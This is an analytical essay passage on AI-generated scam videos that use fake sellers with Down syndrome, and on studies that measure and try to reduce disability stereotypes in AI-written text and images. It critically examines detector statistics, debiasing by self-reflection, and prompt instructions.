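The fakes that spread in 2026 used pity to sell products. According to The Star's *AI-generated videos use Down syndrome to make sales* (2026), an AFP news agency report, AI characters with Down syndrome on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram claimed that people were bullying them for selling lamps, bags and bowls. Some of the pottery shown came from real creators' videos, and one "handmade" bag design was also for sale on Shein, a cheap online retailer. A fact check for the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, Díaz-Merry's *No son macetas hechas por un joven con síndrome de Down* (2026), found a TikTok profile promoting flowerpots supposedly made by a young man who was also AI-generated.

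Nathan Rowe of Down Syndrome International told AFP that the sellers were preying on people with a "slightly paternalistic view of Down syndrome". He thinks the videos take attention and possibly customers from real entrepreneurs with the condition. He also worries that viewers will conclude that people with Down syndrome can't make such things and that any video of them doing so must be AI. That second harm may be harder to repair, because if a potter with Down syndrome makes better pots to compete with a fake account, some viewers will be less likely to believe that he made them.

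The platforms mostly acted after somebody complained. Meta, TikTok and YouTube removed the accounts that CBS showed them, though many others remained. Meta also took down many sexualised videos after a complaint from Down Syndrome International, but it didn't reply when AFP asked about the sellers. Rowe and Pickard want the companies to do more, and Rowe wants them to stop such videos from spreading in the first place.

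#### Who chose the stereotype?

When a researcher in the story audit asked for a story about someone going to a store, the model added the supervision without being asked. The fake accounts are different because a person chose to invent someone with Down syndrome and to make viewers feel pity or desire. Even a model with no stereotypes could produce such a video on request.

The people behind the invented sellers with Down syndrome will use other groups if those sell better. Jeremy Carrasco of the AI research firm Riddance told AFP that the same accounts had offered identical products using elderly characters. Semafor's *AI fuels a social media marketing scam* (2026) describes a similar scheme with bullied teenagers and Christian clothing. The script hardly changes, so the operators seem to have chosen it for profit and then looked for characters to fit.

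Retraining a model to write more independent characters would therefore do little about these accounts. Labels on AI videos, quicker removal and action against the shops would do more. But a model's defaults can also shape videos that are made to deceive. If an operator types only "a man with Down syndrome selling pots", the model's defaults will determine his age, his expression and whether his mother is standing behind him. Some of the fake accounts' captions, such as "So grateful I never gave up on my dream", also closely resemble the posts that models wrote as disabled people in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*. This doesn't prove that a model wrote them, because people have been writing captions like this for years.

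### Do biased texts change what readers think or do?

Baran's fear that users will copy the model is plausible, but the story audit can't confirm it because it compared stories and didn't measure whether reading them changed people. The Special Olympics press release goes beyond the study's findings when it describes AI as already "influencing decisions in areas like jobs, healthcare and education".

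At least one owner of the fake accounts makes money, so some viewers act on what they see. According to Rowe, however, the sellers exploit people who already have a paternalistic view. If he is right, the sellers profit from an existing attitude, and their videos may not create a new one. Sales figures alone couldn't show whether they do.

Concern about AI's recommendations is better founded than concern about its stories. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which people relied too much on AI recommendations even when these were wrong. That research isn't specifically about disability, but staff in disability services could do the same if they used AI to plan somebody's support.

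Ervin and Golub tested an AI system with service notes and assessments for about 30 people with intellectual or developmental disabilities, who had given written consent. In their example, a woman in her mid-thirties loves theatre. When the system had no information about her disability, it suggested acting classes, open mic nights and a community arts programme for discussion at her planning meeting. When the researchers added that she has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, along with her assessment data, it wrote about safeguards, care and staffing.

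Ervin and Golub say that the diagnosis and the wheelchair were the only differences, but their own description also includes the assessment data. Assessments usually list what a person needs help with, so a more clinical answer is partly to be expected. The AI system should nevertheless have suggested acting classes, because the woman still liked theatre. A good plan would have included both the class and a way for her to get there. The test ended with the AI system's suggestions, so it doesn't show whether staff would have followed them.

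None of this evidence measures whether AI text changes attitudes to people with intellectual disabilities. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning adults to read one of two sets of ten stories, each about a character with an intellectual disability. The plots and the support the character receives would be the same, but other people would make the character's decisions in one set, and the character would make them in the other. A week later, all the readers would say how much supervision a new colleague with an intellectual disability should have.

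The effect of ten short stories would probably be small, so the experiment would need many readers. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, each group needs roughly

n = 16 / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.2 would require 400 readers per group, and detecting 0.1 would require 1,600. A third group should read stories written by people, such as charity appeals and local news features, because readers already encounter kindly helpers and inspiring shoppers in them. If those stories changed attitudes as much as the AI stories did, the main danger of the AI stories would be their number.

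## Tests of remedies: detectors, revision prompts and better source material

Persona-L, the tool that simulates people with Down syndrome, can highlight sentences that may contain a stereotype and let the designer decide what to do. Other researchers have built a detector for ableism in hiring conversations or had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers. Microsoft has changed how its image generator depicts people with Down syndrome but, unlike the research projects, has published no measurements of the effect. Some of the projects' measurements are easy to misread.

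### How Persona-L flags a stereotype

Wu and colleagues started with a public collection of sentences labelled as gender stereotypes, profession stereotypes or neutral. To cover Down syndrome, they added 30 sentences about family, education and employment, based on the "myths and truths" pages of Down syndrome organisations. Three people labelled each sentence as a stereotype or neutral and mostly agreed (a kappa of 0.78). The researchers then used GPT-4 to generate about 500 more sentences from these 30 and checked a sample of its labels.

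They trained four small language models to classify the sentences and dropped the weakest. The other three classify every sentence a persona produces. If at least two of them label a sentence as a Down syndrome stereotype, Persona-L highlights it without rewriting it and shows a confidence score and a short GPT-4 explanation.

The combined vote classified 82% of the test sentences correctly, slightly below the best of the three classifiers alone (83%). The 82% mostly reflects sentences about gender and professions, which greatly outnumbered those about Down syndrome. Some of the labels are also strange. "The opera singer on stage was loud" is labeled a stereotype about professions, while a sentence about a man whose siblings talk about him as if he weren't there is labeled neutral.

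### What an F1 score of 99% means

For Down syndrome stereotypes alone, the detector had an F1 score of 99%. F1 combines two kinds of mistake, flagging an acceptable sentence (a false alarm) and failing to flag a stereotype (a miss):

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The test set contained 34 Down syndrome stereotypes, so an F1 of 99% means the detector made exactly one mistake, either a missed stereotype or a false alarm. One mistake gives an F1 of about 98.5%, while two would give only 97%. F1 is more informative than accuracy here because software that never flagged a Down syndrome stereotype would still classify about 98% of the test sentences correctly, but its F1 would be zero.

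One mistake in 34 sentences is a very good result, but the sample is too small to establish how often the detector misses a stereotype. Even if the sentences were a fair sample of real text, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 15%.

The test sentences probably weren't a fair sample, because GPT-4 produced most of the Down syndrome sentences from the same 30 originals. Suppose one original was "People with Down syndrome can't hold a job." GPT-4 might turn it into "Adults with Down syndrome are unable to keep jobs" and "Someone with Down syndrome could never stay employed." If one version is in the training set and the other in the test set, the classifier only has to recognise a paraphrase. A persona is much more likely to say "My boss is like a second mom to me!" than to make such a blunt claim. That sentence doesn't claim anything about what people with Down syndrome can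 do, so training on blunt claims may not help the detector catch it.

Even the classifier that the researchers dropped, which was right only 68% of the time overall, did well on Down syndrome. They attribute this to the category's distinctive language. The classifiers may also have learned to treat any mention of Down syndrome as a sign of a stereotype, if most of the training sentences that mentioned it were stereotypes. This would be a serious problem in Persona-L, where every character has Down syndrome.

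### What happened when caregivers checked the flags

The ten caregivers and professionals in the Persona-L study first looked for stereotypes in the persona's replies without the detector, then turned it on and said whether they agreed with its flags. Wu and colleagues report that the detector missed some subtle stereotypes and was too sensitive elsewhere, flagging sentences that seemed neutral. They call its performance inside Persona-L "suboptimal" but don't say how often it made either kind of error.

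A detector that checks one sentence at a time can't easily find some of the problems the caregivers complained about. "I love music!" is fine on its own, but it becomes part of a stereotype when the persona is just as excited about school, dinner and the bus. To detect this, a detector would have to check the whole conversation, and it would need examples of conversations in which the tone was wrong although each sentence was acceptable.

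The researchers also used the detector to compare Persona-L with GPT-4o on 864 pairs of answers to the same questions. They scored each sentence by the detector's confidence if it flagged the sentence, or one minus that confidence if it called the sentence neutral, and then averaged the scores for each answer. For example, an answer with one sentence flagged at 0.9 and another called neutral at 0.7 would score (0.9 + 0.3) / 2, or 60%. GPT-4o averaged 34.9% and Persona-L 33.6%.

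This 1.3-point difference is statistically significant but tiny, since the scores of individual answers typically varied by about 17 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that retrieving real accounts can reduce stereotypes. That may explain the difference, but the two systems may also have used different models, since the original Persona-L ran on GPT-4o mini. The detector's false alarms make such a small difference even harder to interpret.

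### A detector for hiring conversations

Phutane and colleagues also built a detector from their *ABLEIST* audit of invented hiring managers. It was based on real examples of the text it would have to judge, an advantage over Persona-L's detector. But like the audit, it didn't cover intellectual disability.

Three of the researchers first had to agree on what counted as a harm. They labelled 20 conversations separately, discussed their disagreements and repeated the process twice with new conversations. Their agreement on infantilization, measured on a scale similar to kappa's, rose from 0.19 to 0.48 and then 0.77. The low first score shows that people who study ableism can start with quite different ideas of infantilization. The detector learned the definition this group settled on.

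The researchers used GPT-5's labels from the audit to train a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download. On 60 conversations with human labels, the paper gives the Llama detector a score of 0.867 for infantilization and GPT-5 a score of 0.804, so the small model looks better than its teacher. But the two numbers seem to measure different things. The counts in this table follow from the paper's figures for accuracy, precision and recall:

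| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correctly cleared | F1 for "infantilizing" | Average of F1 for both labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama detector | 39 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 8 | 1 | 11 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Flagging everything | 41 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

GPT-5 is better on both measures. But because 41 of the 60 conversations were infantilizing, software that flagged all 60 would score 0.81 (last row), so 0.87 is less impressive than it sounds.

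The Llama detector rarely misses infantilization, but it wrongly flagged 10 of the 19 acceptable conversations in one test. In another test with 100 conversations, it wrongly flagged 7 of the 18 acceptable ones. These false alarms matter more when infantilization is less common. If a company checked 1,000 texts and 50 were infantilizing, the detector would catch about 48 of them and wrongly flag about 440 others, based on the combined error rates from the two tests. Only about one flag in ten would be correct. The detector could still be useful for choosing texts for people to review, but not for deleting texts automatically.

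### Why ordinary moderation tools found nothing

Phutane and colleagues also ran the conversations through four common tools for detecting toxic or hateful text: OpenAI's moderation model, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, Perspective API and Detoxify. None of them scored any conversation above 0.3, the threshold for flagging, and most scores were close to zero. A research model designed to find covert threats to social groups flagged some conversations, but fewer than the *ABLEIST* method did.

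The four tools probably failed because the hiring managers were polite. A manager who wonders how a blind teacher would control a class uses no insults or threats. The *ABLEIST* labels are broad, so some of the conversations may deserve a low score, but it's implausible that all of them do. A company that relied on these tools would conclude that its recruitment chatbot wasn't biased against disabled people.

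Asking a general-purpose model to look for ableism isn't reliable either. *Common Sense or Ableism?* (Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B could identify quiz questions whose official answers could be wrong for somebody who is autistic or has a vision impairment or long COVID. One official answer was that a light breakfast before work avoids a "full stomach", but for a person with long COVID, indigestion may be a likelier concern. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of the share of ableist questions caught and the share of other questions cleared, ranged from 36% to 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

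These results may understate the models' ability, because the people who labelled the questions hardly agreed with each other. Their average kappas were mostly close to zero and never above 0.29, so even an excellent detector couldn't have matched the labels consistently. Spotting a hidden assumption in a quiz is also a different task from spotting condescension. GPT-5 did much better on the hiring conversations, where its instructions defined infantilization and gave five worked examples.

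### Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its answers

Researchers can also prompt a model to revise its own answers. Iyer, Jha and Pradhan (2025), in *Examining and Mitigating Ability-bias in LLMs via Self-Reflection*, gave GPT-3.5 questions about conditions including Down syndrome and autism, taken from the multiple-choice stereotype test BBQ. After each answer, they asked the model to explain its reasoning, identify any bias or stereotype, and rewrite the answer.

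A third-party summary of the study by Iyer and colleagues gives these results for the 140 ambiguous questions, where the correct answer is that nobody can tell:

| | First answer | Rewritten answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the correct answer | 89 (64%) | 128 (91%) |
| Contained a stereotype | 63 (45%) | 1 (1%) |

At least 39 of the 140 answers, or 28%, must therefore have improved. Eleven answers, or 4% of all 278 in the study, got worse when rewritten. The summary doesn't give the total number that improved, or separate results for Down syndrome.

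The other 138 questions contained enough information to answer. For these, the summary reports unfounded assumptions about the disabled person in 28 first answers and 38 rewritten ones. It describes this as a drop, so either the wording or one of the numbers is wrong. If the numbers are right, rewriting made the model more likely to make such assumptions on these questions.

Recognising bias may not have been what improved the answers to the ambiguous questions. Jha, Kabra and Reddy (2024), in *Biased or Flawed?*, point out that a model can give a stereotyped answer because it misread the text. If GPT-3.5 had overlooked the lack of evidence, simply asking it to check its answer might have worked just as well. Asking about bias also hints that the first answer was wrong, and the safest alternative for an ambiguous question is "can't be determined".

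A prompt that hints at bias can lead a model to find it where there is none. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama 2 7B Chat was good at identifying biased content but also labeled over 90% of unbiased content as biased. The paper warns that the way these tests ask their questions can also lead models to give evasive answers. The equivalent in a story might be leaving out the character's disability.

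GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest. But the method needs no retraining, so researchers could easily try it on a current model. They should ask for stories as well as quiz answers, and include a comparison group in which the revision prompt doesn't mention bias.

### Better source material and further training

Detectors and rewriting deal with a stereotype after the model has produced it. Wu and colleagues also propose changing Persona-L's source material. People with Down syndrome, their relatives and their supporters would describe daily life through surveys, structured prompts or guided storytelling. Caregivers and experts would then help review the contributions for accuracy and sensitivity.

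This is still a proposal, and the review could undermine it. If a man writes that his support worker is annoying and his day centre is boring, a well-meaning reviewer might cut the complaint as insensitive. The collection would then be as cheerful as the charity websites that Persona-L already uses. Contributors should be able to see any changes and reject them, with help if they need it.

Retrieval made Persona-L more accurate but didn't make its characters sound real, so better accounts may also improve a persona's facts more than its tone. One solution would be to show designers the original passages alongside the model's answer, if the people who wrote them agree. A designer would then see how somebody with Down syndrome described a bad day at work, even if the model turned it into a lesson about teamwork.

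Further training can affect the model's style as well as its facts, and Microsoft has tried it with images. In May 2025, Lay-Flurrie's *AI in Action* announced that Bing Image Creator would depict autism and Down syndrome more accurately after work with disabled people, outside partners and AI researchers. Disability Scoop's *Microsoft Tweaking AI Depictions Of People With Autism, Other Conditions* (2025) reports that similar changes for dwarfism, blindness, low vision and limb difference followed in November. Earlier versions had drawn people with dwarfism as fantasy characters and blind people wearing blindfolds.

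Some of these improvements should be easy to see, such as the absence of blindfolds. For Down syndrome, the evidence is a pair of sample images and Microsoft's statement that feedback has been "overwhelmingly" positive. A proper test would generate a few hundred images from the same prompts before and after the change, then have people with Down syndrome compare them without knowing which were new. That test wouldn't show whether Microsoft's chatbot writes better stories about people with Down syndrome.

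Special Olympics is working with Microsoft too. According to Microsoft, Special Olympics staff use its Copilot chatbot for emails, notes and translation, and the two organisations want to make Copilot accessible to everyone. That goal is separate from reducing bias, because an accessible chatbot could still write condescending stories. Neither organisation has reported a change in how Copilot portrays people with intellectual disabilities. Special Olympics could check for one by repeating its story audit on Copilot before and after any changes to the chatbot.

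### One story in three versions

A remedy can also replace one stereotype with another. Imagine three versions of a story about Martin, who is 52, has an intellectual disability and needs a winter coat:

| Portrayal | Story |
|---|---|
| Dependent | Martin's sister took him to buy a coat. She picked a sensible blue one and paid while he waited by the door. "Good boy," she said, and Martin beamed. |
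| Idealised | Martin walked into the shop alone and knew at once which coat was right. He needed no help from anyone. The other customers wished they had half his courage. |
| Specific | Martin wanted the green coat, though his sister said the blue one was warmer. Prices confuse him, so he asked her to check that he would still have his bus fare. He bought the green one and was cold by Thursday. |

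The idealised story avoids showing Martin as dependent by removing all his support, then presents buying a coat as an admirable achievement. It resembles the upbeat posts that models write in the voice of disabled people. In the specific story, Martin gets help with money but makes the decision himself. The decision turns out badly, as anyone's might, and the narrator doesn't conclude that his sister should have chosen for him.

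Software that only counted how often somebody helps Martin would penalise the specific story and pass the idealised one. The *ABLEIST* measures carry a similar risk. Their examples of harm include a hiring manager's suggestion, "We could provide him with assistive technology and a dedicated assistant to help". This suggestion can be patronising if nobody has asked the candidate what he needs. But if developers trained a recruitment model to avoid every such remark, it might stop mentioning accommodations that disabled employees need and are often legally entitled to.

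Instructions can have the same effect. "Show Martin as independent" tends to produce the idealised story, while "Martin decides which coat to buy, and his sister helps only with the money" is much more likely to produce the specific one. The second instruction works only because the user has already decided what support Martin needs. A company couldn't put it in a system prompt for every story, because every character with an intellectual disability would then need a sister's help with money.

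A more general instruction might be "The character makes the main decision. Include support only where this person would use it, and vary it between stories." To test it, researchers could have a model write several hundred stories with this instruction, several hundred with "show the character as independent", and several hundred with neither. Readers, including people with intellectual disabilities, would record who made the main decision, what help the character received and whether the narrator praised the character for something ordinary. The independence instruction would have overcorrected if characters made more decisions but lost nearly all their support. The general instruction would be worth using if characters made more decisions and received a realistic variety of support. Developers could add it without retraining the model.
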